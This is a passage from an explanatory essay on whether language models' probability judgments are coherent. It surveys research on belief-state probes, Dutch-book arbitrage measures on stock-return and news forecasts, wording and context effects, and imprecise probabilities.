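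The problem largely disappeared when a model wrote the counts down. Three of the open models that reasoned first treated the 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67, whether they saw the full sequence or a summary. Two commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also came near 64 in both cases, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the full sequence. Software that replaces a long record with a summary can therefore leave a model's current credence unchanged but alter how it responds to later evidence.

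### Beliefs about hidden causes

If a model recomputes its beliefs from the text, some trace of them may appear in its activations. Hidden Markov models give a precise way to look for that trace. One such process emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle it started gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3, and these probabilities are her belief state. She updates them by Bayes' rule after each digit she sees.

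Before she sees anything, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after she sees "10", but she now knows that the next digit is not the random one. At the start, the next two digits could have been "00", but that is no longer possible. So a belief state can contain information about the future that is missing from the next-token probabilities.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on data from such processes and used linear regression to look for the correct belief states in the activations. In one process, the possible belief states form a fractal, and the same fractal appeared in a flat slice of the model's 64-dimensional activations. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief state was paired with which input. In another process, many belief states shared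 the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the model's internal representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31).

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended this to six ordinary language models that had not been trained for the task. The models read sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes, most of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Balcells and colleagues then overwrote the part of the activations the probes had identified. The models' predictions stayed about as good when the correct belief state was inserted, but became much worse when an unrelated one was. The models therefore use the information the probes found.

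They had deliberately chosen processes that the models predicted well, and the models needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before their predictions settled. Also, in many processes the last few letters reveal most of what an observer can know about the current state, while every toss counts equally toward an estimate of a coin's bias. That may be why models can track hidden states well and still misjudge how much evidence 64 tosses provide.

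Activations could also hold a belief that the text never states. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tests this with a guessing game in which a model must secretly choose an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. The model's answers can all be consistent even while the object it would name changes from one turn to the next. The model could in principle keep its original choice, because the activations from the point of choosing stay the same as the text grows, but later passes have to read the choice from them.

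Li and colleagues wrote a belief about the coin directly into the activations, with no tosses to support it. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses erased most of it, leaving at most 12% in one and 24% in the other, compared with about 42% for a belief based on real tosses. In Qwen3.8-27B, which replaces attention with a running internal state in three quarters of its layers, the inserted belief lasted about as well as one based on real tosses. Because they tested only one model of this type, it is hard to know whether the architecture made the difference.

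### Text the model writes itself

A model also adds to its own context. It may write several pages of reasoning about whether a bill will pass, receive no new outside information, and end with a different probability from the one it would have given at the start. Hedden's ideal agent could not do this, because P(H | E) already reflects everything that follows from E.

A less than ideal agent can make such a change just by calculating. She might give a 30% chance that 8,051 is prime, then notice that it equals 83 × 97. Her credence drops to zero without any new information from outside, and it is now closer to what it should have been all along. Logical induction, discussed later, is a theory of credences that improve in this way. The gains from reasoning in ProteinWorld look like this too.

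But self-written text can also act as false evidence. Suppose an agent has seen two heads, imagines a third toss, and then counts it as real. With probability 3/4 she imagines heads and raises her credence in heads to 4/5, and with probability 1/4 she imagines tails and lowers it to 3/5. The average is still 3/4, so she passes the martingale test, but both new credences are wrong given the tosses she has actually seen. If two copies of a model imagined different tosses, a bettor could buy a $1 bet on heads from one for 60 cents and sell it to the other for 80 cents.

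Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with each answer added to the text. Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities for the options drifted for about five answers and then settled. The paper describes the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which seems too generous because, on a set of common-sense questions, the answers these sequences favoured were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered once in the usual way. Starting the sequence with five independently drawn answers reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%.

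He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied ordinary written reasoning. They had a separate model read each step and estimate the probability it expressed, then fitted a line relating the change in probability to its starting value. If reasoning moves credences in no predictable direction, the slope should be zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so high probabilities tended to rise relative to low ones. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for debates about values. At a slope of 0.037, an answer that starts at 90% moves about 3 percentage points further upward in one step than an answer that starts at 10%.

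He et al. call this belief entrenchment. The forecasting setups with steeper slopes also tended to be less accurate, and a slope of 0.04 went with forecasts worse than answering 50% to everything. This correlation doesn't prove that the drift caused the errors, but it would be surprising if reasoning had only corrected overly cautious first answers by moving them away from 50%. Random mistakes in reading the starting probabilities can't explain the positive slope, since they would make it negative.

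A piece of reasoning can contain both calculation and false evidence. When the models that Li and colleagues tested wrote out their counts, they gave the tosses nearly the right weight, but they also followed the written total even when they had miscounted. Once a model has written "49 heads" for a record with 48, it computes its later answers from a text that contains both the tosses and the mistake.

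## Measured sure losses on logically linked questions

A model that writes down a wrong count will use the same count for the rest of the conversation. If it counts again in each session, two of its answers may rest on different counts, and a bettor can profit from the difference. To measure how much such a bettor could make, Andrews and Sarkar asked language models about stock returns, one question per session, and computed the best possible Dutch book against each set of answers.

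### Arbitrage profit

In one of their examples, a model put the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations at 0.4000, and the chance that it would fall between 0 and 1 at 0.3833. It put the chance of the whole range, −1 to 1, at 0.8167, although the two parts add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can therefore profit by buying the two narrow bets and selling the wide one. Suppose each bet pays a third of a dollar if it wins, so that the stakes total $1. The bettor pays 26.11 cents for the narrow bets and receives 27.22 cents for the wide one. If the return falls between −1 and 1, he collects a third of a dollar and owes the same amount, and if it falls outside that range, no bet pays, so he keeps 1.11 cents in either case.

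With many questions, the best combination of bets is harder to spot, but a linear program can find it. This is a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. Andrews and Sarkar divide the possible outcomes into atoms, the finest outcomes that the questions distinguish. Let M(i, j) be 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 if it doesn't. Let p(i) be the model's probability for event i, and b(i) the bettor's stake on it, which is negative if he bets against it. His profit in atom j is

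Σ b(i)(M(i, j) − p(i)),

added up over all the events. The arbitrage profit is the largest amount he can be sure of making in every atom when the sizes of his stakes add up to at most 1. Without that limit, he could double his profit by doubling his bets.

Arbitrage profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. In the example, raising the first two answers by 0.0111 each and lowering the third by 0.0111 would make them add up. The three changes together have to close a gap of 0.0334, so they can't all be smaller. In general, the arbitrage profit is the smallest number ε such that some coherent forecast lies within ε of every answer.

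Half of the proof extends the earlier argument that coherent prices allow no Dutch book. If a coherent forecast q is within ε of every answer, the bettor's expected profit under q is Σ b(i)(q(i) − p(i)). This is at most ε because his stakes add up to at most 1. His guaranteed profit can't exceed his expected profit, so it is also at most ε.

The other half follows from a game in which the bettor picks the stakes and an opponent picks the chances of the atoms to keep the bettor's expected profit low. By the minimax theorem, that profit is the same whoever moves first. If the bettor moves first, the opponent puts all the probability on the atom that is worst for the bettor, so the expected profit is the arbitrage profit. If the opponent moves first, she picks the coherent forecast nearest to the model's answers, and the bettor stakes everything on the event where the two differ most. The expected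 profit is then the distance between the forecast and the answers. Dragonevskiy gives much the same proof and traces the result to papers by Schervish and colleagues in 2002 and by De Bona and Finger in 2015.

For a claim and its negation, the arbitrage profit is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two answers. The seller with credences of 0.4 in a parcel's arrival and 0.4 in its absence lost 20 cents on stakes of $2, so her arbitrage profit is 0.10. Adding questions to a set never lowers the arbitrage profit, since the bettor can ignore the new ones, but it may make the calculation much longer. Four days of returns, each sorted into one of four ranges, make 256 atoms. Dragonevskiy notes that checking an arbitrary set of claims for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

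### Fourteen questions about tomorrow's return

Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading days between August and December 2025 at random, and two stocks for each day. For each of the 100 stock-days, the prompt listed the stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, without naming the company. The next day's return could fall below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or at 1 or above. These four ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the models gave each event a probability to four decimal places. Each question had its own session, to mimic users who share no context.

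The study covers 15 models, but 345,500 of its 365,100 elicitations went to one of them, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. This model had seemed unusually coherent in early trials. It was also released just before the forecast period, so its training data could not have included the outcomes.

Its mean arbitrage profit was 0.0021. On average, some coherent forecast lay within about 0.2 percentage points of all 14 answers. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain these profits, because it moves each answer by at most 0.00005 and so can't create a profit larger than that. At the other extreme, Mistral Small 3.2 had a mean profit of 0.199. The nearest coherent forecast differed from at least one of its answers by about 20 percentage points on average.

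More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately. The rank correlation between arbitrage profit and forecasting error, measured by the average Brier score per question, was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. But the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, with Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216 while arbitrage profits varied about a hundredfold. The training data for some of the newer models may have included these returns. A model that had memorized an outcome would give forecasts about it that were both accurate and coherent, which could explain part of the correlation. A perfectly coherent forecaster can still be very inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow.

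Questions that linked two stocks or two days led to larger losses for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding 16 questions about pairs of events, such as stock A landing in one range and stock B in another, raised the mean profit by 0.0024. A larger set was likely to raise profit somewhat, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Each set contained questions about the four ranges for one stock and about four joint events. In the "linked" sets, the joint events combined one of these ranges with each of the other stock's four ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the "dispersed" sets, the joint events were spread over different ranges, so no such sum applied. Profits were 0.0010 higher in the linked sets than in the dispersed sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison with two days.

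This need not mean the model reasons worse about linked questions. A forecaster whose errors were the same size in both kinds of set would tend to lose more in the linked ones, because the extra equation gives the bettor one more rule to exploit.

The method doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so it also works for distant forecasts. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about the return on a single day two, five or ten years later, the mean profits were between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the mean profit for the next day's return.

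### Steady answers that don't fit together

Random sampling caused most of the losses for the person who recalled five days of weather at a time, but not for GPT-OSS-120B. The model answered 95% of the questions identically in all five repeats, and averaging the five answers before looking for a Dutch book reduced the profit only modestly. Its answers to a given prompt are steady, even from one session to the next, but its answers to different questions don't agree with each other. The other models answered each question only once, so randomness may play a larger part in their losses.

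Asking all 14 questions in a single prompt reduced the loss almost to zero, leaving about as much as rounding could cause. Pairing each event with its complement also reduced the loss, but pairing less closely related events increased it, so asking about several events at once is not enough to reduce the loss. The events apparently have to constrain one another in a way that the model can use.

GPT-OSS-120B can therefore produce a coherent forecast from 60 returns, and most of its incoherence arises because it works out each answer separately. In the first example, its answers of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60 to four decimal places. The model may have counted 24 and 23 returns in the two halves of the range but 49 in the whole. Andrews and Sarkar do not propose this explanation, but two of their other results fit it. Losses fell when the prompt supplied the counts,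 and rose sharply when the prompt told the model to do the counting itself. The model's answers to the same question hardly vary, so if miscounting is the cause, it must usually repeat the same mistake.

The coherent list has two possible explanations. The model may have a single estimate of the stock's prospects, which it reports with small errors when it answers one question at a time. Or it may have no single estimate until it writes the list, where it can fit each later answer to the earlier ones. In the second case, Schwarz's stability condition fails, because answering one question changes the answer to the next. Comparing the listed answers with the separate ones would help decide between these explanations. The first is quite plausible for GPT-OSS-120B, because its separate answers are close to a coherent forecast. It is less plausible for Mistral Small 3.2, whose separate answers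 are so far apart that it is hard to say what single estimate the model would be reporting.

Andrews and Sarkar tested only one kind of forecast and varied the prompts for only one model. That model's losses also rose when the prompt contained irrelevant personal remarks. They warn that asking the questions differently might change the models' ranking.

### Forecasts about the news

Researchers had found similar violations in earlier models. Lukas Fluri and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed simple checks on forecasts and their negations. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths tested several families of models on probability identities. According to *Latent Coherence*, they found the same pattern of errors that sampling accounts of judgment explain in people. Sampling accounts fit GPT-OSS-120B less well, because they predict answers that vary each time a question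 is asked.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models from that year questions about current events, drawn from prediction markets and news articles. They applied ten checks to the answers. One requires the probabilities given for a question and its negation to add up to 1. Another requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both. They applied each check to small groups of questions, whereas Andrews and Sarkar tested everything the axioms imply for a whole set.

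The bettor in Paleka and colleagues trades with an automated market maker that starts from the model's probabilities. If he moves the price of a claim from p to p′, he gains log(p′/p) if the claim is true and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false. For answers a and b to a question and its negation, his largest guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 give him about 0.010, and answers of 0.89 and 0.01 give him about 0.057. Each pair sums to 0.10 away from 1, so each pair's arbitrage profit, as Andrews and Sarkar define it, would be 0.05. The logarithmic measure is better when small probabilities matter, as in forecasts of rare disasters.

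Paleka and colleagues counted a forecaster as failing a check if a bettor could make a sure profit of 0.01 or more from its answers. A forecaster that gave two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election would lose about that much. By this standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the market questions and 52% of the news questions. It did about as badly on the paraphrase check, which requires the same answer to a reworded question.

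They also found that the link between coherence and accuracy depends on which coherence check is used. Across models, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For violations of the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation check without knowing anything, so one would expect this check to be less closely related to accuracy.

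Paleka and colleagues then tried to repair the forecasts. Their system asks a model related questions, works out which coherent probabilities a bettor would trade towards, and answers with the one for the original question. This made forecasts more consistent on the checks the system used, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. The repaired forecasts can also still disagree. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Combining each answer with the next gives about 0.55 for the question and 0.65 for its paraphrase.

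### A model that outputs only probabilities

*Beyond Calibration* tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. Each of 160 items had exactly one of three labels. Separate questions asked whether a given label applied, whether it did not, whether one of the other two did, and which of the three it was. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.064, about five times what its variation between repeats would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. A bettor could therefore sell Jev a bet on each label that pays $1 if the label is correct, collect an average of $1.14 per item, and pay out only $1.

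For comparison, the study put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. The sum of its probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 when the experimenters used next-token probabilities, and by 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities. On average, the next-token sums were below 1 and the stated sums were above 1, so a bettor would usually buy both bets from the model under the first method and sell both to it under the second. The next-token error was largest for the label "entailment", which averaged 0.11 while its negation averaged 0.42. At those prices, a bettor could buy both bets for 53 cents and collect $1.

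Jev's average miss stayed at 0.064 when all ten questions about an item were put in a single request, while GPT-OSS-120B gave a nearly perfect list. This may be because GPT-OSS-120B writes its answers one after another and can fit later ones to earlier ones, while Jev computes each answer without using the others. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, so this is a guess. If it is right, asking related questions together helps only when one answer can influence another.

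### The strongest recent models

Incoherence of this size is not inevitable. *Beyond Calibration* cites a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to 1 almost perfectly, and *Latent Coherence* tested seven models from 2026 on a harder rule, the law of total probability. In one of its problems, several newspapers report on whether a factory will close. The chance that one paper is careful is 0.258. The chance of closure is 0.114 if that paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must therefore be

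0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The models had to infer all these numbers from the newspapers' records, and they answered each question in a separate call. The direct answer differed from the one implied by the model's other answers by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. All seven models were nearly coherent on the simpler problems that stated every chance as a number. The gaps were largest when the claim had several parts and the prompt described the chances in words such as "usually".

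The causes varied between models. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds, or about 6 percentage points near a probability of 50%. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording of the question, so averaging over several wordings would remove much of the problem. More of Gemini's gap stayed the same across wordings, just as GPT-OSS-120B's losses stayed the same across repeats. Models that wrote longer reasoning were no more coherent.

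A large gap was a useful sign that an answer was wrong. When a model's gap was above 0.5 in log-odds, its direct answers were two to five times as far from the truth as when the gap was below 0.1. Part of this difference follows from logic, because two figures that disagree can't both be right.

### Incoherent answers and incoherent beliefs

Andrews and Sarkar caution that they measure the coherence of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its beliefs in any meaningful sense. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that if a model's answers break the probability axioms, then its beliefs are incoherent, its answers do not reflect its beliefs, or both.

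Matta and colleagues propose a way to tell whether the fault lies in the model's beliefs or in the measure of confidence. It lies in the beliefs if the measure stays the same when the question is paraphrased but still breaks the axioms. The test is sensible, but their main result does not pass it. They gave a Qwen model two-step questions, such as who is married to the director of a certain film. Anyone who gets the whole question right must also get the second step right, so once the director is identified, the model should be at least as confident about the second step as about the whole question. They measured confidence by sampling 16 replies and taking the share that agreed. By this measure, the model broke the rule on 31% of questions. The model's self-reported confidence broke it on as few as 4.9%, but mainly because nearly all the reported figures were close to 100%.

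They attribute the 31% to the model rather than to the measure. However, the sampled measure also shifted by 0.163 on average when they paraphrased a question, so by their own test the measure could be at fault. They also conclude that sampling noise was not the cause, because one sign of inconsistency grew when they drew more samples. But that sign appears to be the spread between scores, which can widen simply because there are more scores. Keeling and Street's doubt about whether agreement among sampled answers reflects confidence also applies to the sampled measure.

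The repeated answers from GPT-OSS-120B are better evidence against noise. They don't rule out that the model has a coherent estimate and miscalculates when it reports part of it, and its nearly perfect list gives this some support. Anyone who bets at the separate prices loses the same amount in either case, but a miscalculated price is a different fault from an incoherent belief.

The measure also assumes that one agent gave all the answers. Every session in the stock experiment had the same forecaster role, as Andrews recommends. In the basic version, sessions about the same stock-day also had the same 60 returns, so no difference in evidence or character could justify their disagreement.

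## Answers that change with wording and accumulated context

Andrews and Sarkar found sure losses by combining a model's answers about several events. An agent can also lose money by putting two different prices on the same claim, as happened when rain got a 25% chance in one session and a 50% chance in the other.

### An agent that answers at random

Suppose an agent is asked repeatedly to price a bet that pays $1 if some claim is true, and each time it quotes 40 or 60 cents with equal chance. It will buy or sell at the price it has just quoted. A bettor who hears each quote before choosing a side buys at 40 cents and sells at 60. After one purchase and one sale, the two bets cancel out and he keeps 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

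He may have to wait for this. The chance that the first n quotes are all the same is 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is 1/2 after two quotes, 1/16 after five and about 1/500 after ten. In ten quotes he completes an average of 3.8 such pairs, worth about 75 cents. Any unmatched bets are ordinary gambles that he could lose.

A bettor who must choose his sides before hearing the quotes makes nothing on average. If he commits to buying at the first price and selling at the second, he gains 20 cents a quarter of the time, loses 20 cents a quarter of the time, and otherwise breaks even.

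The bettor here can't list all his bets before trading, as he could in a true Dutch book. His strategy almost always succeeds eventually, but he has no guarantee until the agent has quoted both prices. The agent may also never consider both bets fair at the same time. The bettor's profit shows that the agent's prices aren't stable, which is a different fault from holding incoherent credences at one time.

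### Two authors with different styles

If the wording of a question determines the price, the bettor can find out in advance that one wording gets 40 cents and another gets 60, then use the first to buy and the second to sell. The loss is certain from the start, provided that both prices bind the same agent.

Dragonevskiy proved in September 2026 that training a model to predict text can produce this kind of gap even if training succeeds perfectly. Suppose a corpus contains 100 documents by Anna, who always asserts that a certain manuscript is genuine, and 100 by Ben, who always denies it. Anna writes formally in 80 of hers and casually in 20, and Ben does the reverse. Of the 100 formal documents, 80 are Anna's, so after a formal opening a perfect predictor gives an 80% chance that the text will call the manuscript genuine. After a casual opening, it gives 20%. If we treat these figures as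 credences, a bettor can ask casually and buy a $1 bet that the manuscript is genuine for 20 cents, then ask formally and sell the bet back for 80 cents. The bettor keeps 60 cents whether or not the manuscript is genuine.

Let ρ be the correlation between style and author, which is 0.6 here. The two credences are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, so the bettor gains ρ dollars on each pair of $1 bets. Andrews and Sarkar's measure divides this gain by the total stakes of $2, so the arbitrage profit is 0.30.

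The predictor is coherent within either style. After a formal opening, for example, it gives 80% to "genuine" and 20% to "not genuine". A model that ignored style would answer 50% both times and be safe from the bettor, but it would predict the corpus less well, with an average log loss (the usual training penalty) of 0.69 instead of 0.50. More data or a larger model would not remove the gap between the answers in the two styles, since even the best possible predictor would have it. Dragonevskiy concludes that only a training objective that compares answers across contexts can close the gap.

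Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about who wrote a document in this corpus and that a good predictor should use it, so he does not accuse the model of a Bayesian error. He argues that the situation changes when people start asking the model questions. A user who asks casually has not made the manuscript any more likely to be a forgery. The user was free to choose either style, and training on prediction never taught the model that this choice is uninformative.

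This is convincing for wordings that a user picks freely, such as English or French, but other wordings carry evidence. Someone who asks "Why did the merger fail?" probably has reason to think it failed, so a model may sensibly give a higher probability of failure than if asked "Did the merger fail?" The law of one price should apply only to interchangeable wordings.

It is also debatable whose beliefs the bettor has exploited. Anna and Ben are each consistent, and he profits from their disagreement, as the bookmaker did with the married couple. If the model is only imitating authors, its 80% is a prediction about a text, not a credence about a manuscript. But a company that lets people bet at the model's prices loses 60 cents either way.

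### Measured gaps between formats

Dragonevskiy also looked for such gaps in four small open-weight models. The questions were about invented objects and real facts, such as which of two mountains is higher. One format called for yes or no in Russian, and another for true or false in English. The table gives profits per unit staked.

| Model | Linked claims in one format (median) | Same claim in two formats (mean) | Claims with a two-format profit above 0.25 |
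|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A profit of 0.151 means the two prices for a claim differed by 30 percentage points on average. Random sampling can't explain the difference, because Dragonevskiy read the probabilities directly from the model's distribution over the first token of its answer.

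Some errors on negations were large despite the low medians within one format. For the smallest model in the Russian format, the median profit from a claim and its negation was 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5, so in a typical pair it gave both statements probabilities near 0 or both near 1. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and about who was older than whom, but the median profit from negations and paraphrases was 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. That model also gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for most claims. Extreme answers can satisfy several of the tests within a format without much knowledge, so its low median is weak evidence that it handles uncertainty well.

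These results fit the theorem, but they don't test it, as Dragonevskiy acknowledges. Russian and English writers presumably agree about which mountains are higher, so disagreement between them is not an obvious explanation for those errors. The two formats also differ in both language and answer words, so it is hard to say what caused the gaps.

The method of reading answers can create gaps too. In an early run, one answer letter clashed with the first token of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the model's apparent answers, and Dragonevskiy discarded the run. He also excluded a third format, a numbered choice, from the comparison in the table. Its answers barely correlated with those in the other two formats and flipped when the prompt began with an irrelevant remark.

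### Coffee, a phone battery and a gut feeling

Andrews and Sarkar tested irrelevant remarks more systematically in their experiment on stock returns with GPT-OSS-120B, adding one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast. In one note, the person wrote "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and in another, that their phone battery was at 70%. In others, the person expressed fear or optimism about the stock, or mentioned having savings invested in it. In one, the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

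At least six of the seven notes significantly increased the arbitrage profit. The gut-feeling and optimism notes had the largest effects, and such details could raise the profit about tenfold.

Every question in a set came with the same note, so the bettor never paired a prompt that mentioned coffee with one that didn't. With the note, the model's 14 answers were less coherent with one another. If the note had only made the model more optimistic about the stock, the answers could have moved together and stayed coherent.

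A pull towards 70% would have this effect. Suppose the model moves each answer a tenth of the way to 0.7. An event at 0.4 rises to 0.43 and its complement rises from 0.6 to 0.61, so the two add up to 1.04. That gives an arbitrage profit of 0.02, roughly ten times the 0.0021 that Andrews and Sarkar measured without any note. They don't offer this explanation, but it would account for the size of the largest effects. It might be reasonable for one session to give a little weight to the person's guess, but another session gets the same guess of 70% about the opposite event. Giving weight to the phone battery would not be reasonable even in a single session.

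Relevant information could also make the answers less coherent. Naming the company increased the profit slightly, and adding a recent headline about the company increased it a good deal. Forecasts for the next day were more coherent when the prompt asked the model to think about the next three days rather than the next two.

### After a debate or a long read

A long context can change a model's opinion more thoroughly than a passing remark can. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two opposing positions, gave them a task, and then asked again. In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure before answering questions on subjects such as gun control.

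They also tested whether the models acted on their opinions. For example, one might expect a model that supports veganism to choose a vegan restaurant. Another model judged which position each action implied. The table shows how often the models changed sides in their answers and in their actions.

| Model | Debate: answers | Debate: actions | Reading: answers | Reading: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
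| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

A model's answers and actions match only partly. After a debate, Claude changed its actions more often than its answers, and DeepSeek did the opposite. Even where the two rates are similar, the model may not have changed its answer and its action on the same questions. When one model tried to persuade another in a related task, stated opinions changed early in the conversation, while actions kept changing as it grew longer.

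GPT-5's 54.7% is the share of answers that switched sides, not the size of the change in its credences. An agent that tossed a coin each time would switch on half of the questions without learning anything. When Geng and colleagues asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its original position after a debate. This measure can also register random variation, since an agent that answered 40 or 60 at random would move 10 points on average.

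Randomness is unlikely to explain most of the changes, at least on the political questions. GPT-5 changed its answers to only 1.7% of those after researching a topic on the web, which left mostly short excerpts and summaries in its context, compared with 13.5% after reading the long texts. The models' opinions also tended to move towards the politics of what they had read.

A change of mind after a debate may be reasonable, since the other side may have had good arguments. To test whether specific arguments were responsible, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each question. Grok 4 switched its answers on 90% of a smaller set of questions after reading the original conservative texts, and it still switched on 90% after they blanked out the 200 most relevant sentences. They conclude that the general tone of the reading matters more than particular information.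 But the 50 most relevant sentences from the same texts also produced a 90% switch on their own. It seems that either the arguments or the surrounding text was enough to change Grok's answers.

None of these changes amounts to a Dutch book, because nobody can settle a bet on whether gun control is a good idea. The risk of exploitation would be greater with forecasts. A bettor who could choose what a model read might buy a bet from it, show it an article, and then sell the bet back at a higher price.

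Later experiments found that a longer context does not always have a larger effect. *AMEL* (2026) tested how a model judges an item after a run of earlier verdicts that were 90% "yes" or 90% "no". The effect was about as large after 5 verdicts as after 50. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) added a single statement before factual questions. A false statement cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy also fell when the statement was true, and even when it was the answer the model had given without context.

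Context also changes what researchers find inside a model, not just its answers. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the directions in a model's activations that seem to mark facts can shift during a conversation, and that the shifts appear to be more dramatic in larger models. The paper leaves open whether such a shift changes what the model represents as true or only reflects the role it is playing. A probe that works at the start of a conversation may therefore not establish what the model believes later.

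### One noisy credence, several credences or a range

GPT-OSS-120B's answers hardly change when a question is repeated word for word, yet a remark about coffee made them less coherent. It therefore doesn't behave like an agent that has a single credence and reports it with random errors, since such an agent's answers would vary as much between repeats as between rewordings. That description does fit the agent that quotes 40 or 60 cents at random. Its answers vary between 0.4 and 0.6, and we could say that it has a credence of 0.5.

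An agent's credence may not show in any single answer. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, mentions the possibility that an agent's credence is some kind of average of how it does bet and how it would bet. For Dragonevskiy's perfect predictor, the average over the two styles would be 50%. If the answers in each context are coherent, so is their average. But when new evidence arrives, averaging the conditional credences from each context does not generally give the same result as conditioning the average credences on that evidence.

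We could instead say that the agent has a separate, determinate credence in each context, and that elicitation invariance fails. This fits the measurements better, because it allows for steady answers that differ between wordings. But we would then have to attribute one opinion about a stock to the model when its context mentions a cup of coffee and another when it doesn't. Many of these credences would explain little beyond the next answer.

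The agent's credence may also be a range rather than a single number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), we can think of such a state as a committee whose members each have precise credences. The lowest and highest of these credences are the ends of the range. The entry distinguishes an indefinite opinion from a definite one that questions don't measure accurately. An agent whose answers vary could have either kind of opinion.

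Peter Walley, whose condition for avoiding sure loss came up earlier, defined the ends of a range by betting rates, as *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) explains. If the agent would pay at most l(A) for a $1 bet on A and would sell one for no less than u(A), his condition requires a coherent credence function p with

l(A) ≤ p(A) ≤ u(A)

for every claim it has priced.

An agent with wide ranges between its buying and selling prices can still face a sure loss. Suppose three candidates apply for a job that one of them is certain to get. For each candidate, the agent would pay up to 35 cents for a $1 bet that she gets it and would sell the bet for no less than 90 cents. A bookmaker can sell the agent all three bets for $1.05 and pay out only $1. No coherent credences fit these ranges, because three numbers of at least 0.35 can't add up to 1. The ranges for equivalent wordings of a claim also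 have to overlap. If an agent's range is 20 to 40 cents in one wording and 50 to 70 in another, a bettor can buy the bet from the agent at 40 under the first wording and sell it back at 50 under the second.

A model's varying answers don't by themselves show that it has a range of this kind. An agent with a range from 0.4 to 0.6, in Walley's sense, won't pay more than 40 cents or sell for less than 60. The agent that quotes at random between the same end points will sometimes pay 60 cents and sometimes sell for 40, which is how it loses money. To act like Walley's agent, a language model would have to quote separate buying and selling prices or decline to trade between them.

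### Elga's two bets

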